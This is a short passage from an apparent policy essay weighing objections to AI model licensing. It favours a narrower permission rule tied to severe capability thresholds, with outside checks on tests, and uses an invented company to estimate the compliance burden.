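These objections are strongest against requiring a licence for every advanced model. They are weaker against a narrower rule that requires permission only if a model has crossed a severe threshold or the developer cannot rule this out. The rule would have to cover large-scale internal use. It would also need outside checks on the tests, because a company could otherwise avoid needing permission by reporting a low score. For the invented company, complying would take roughly the three weeks that its own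 policy already required.
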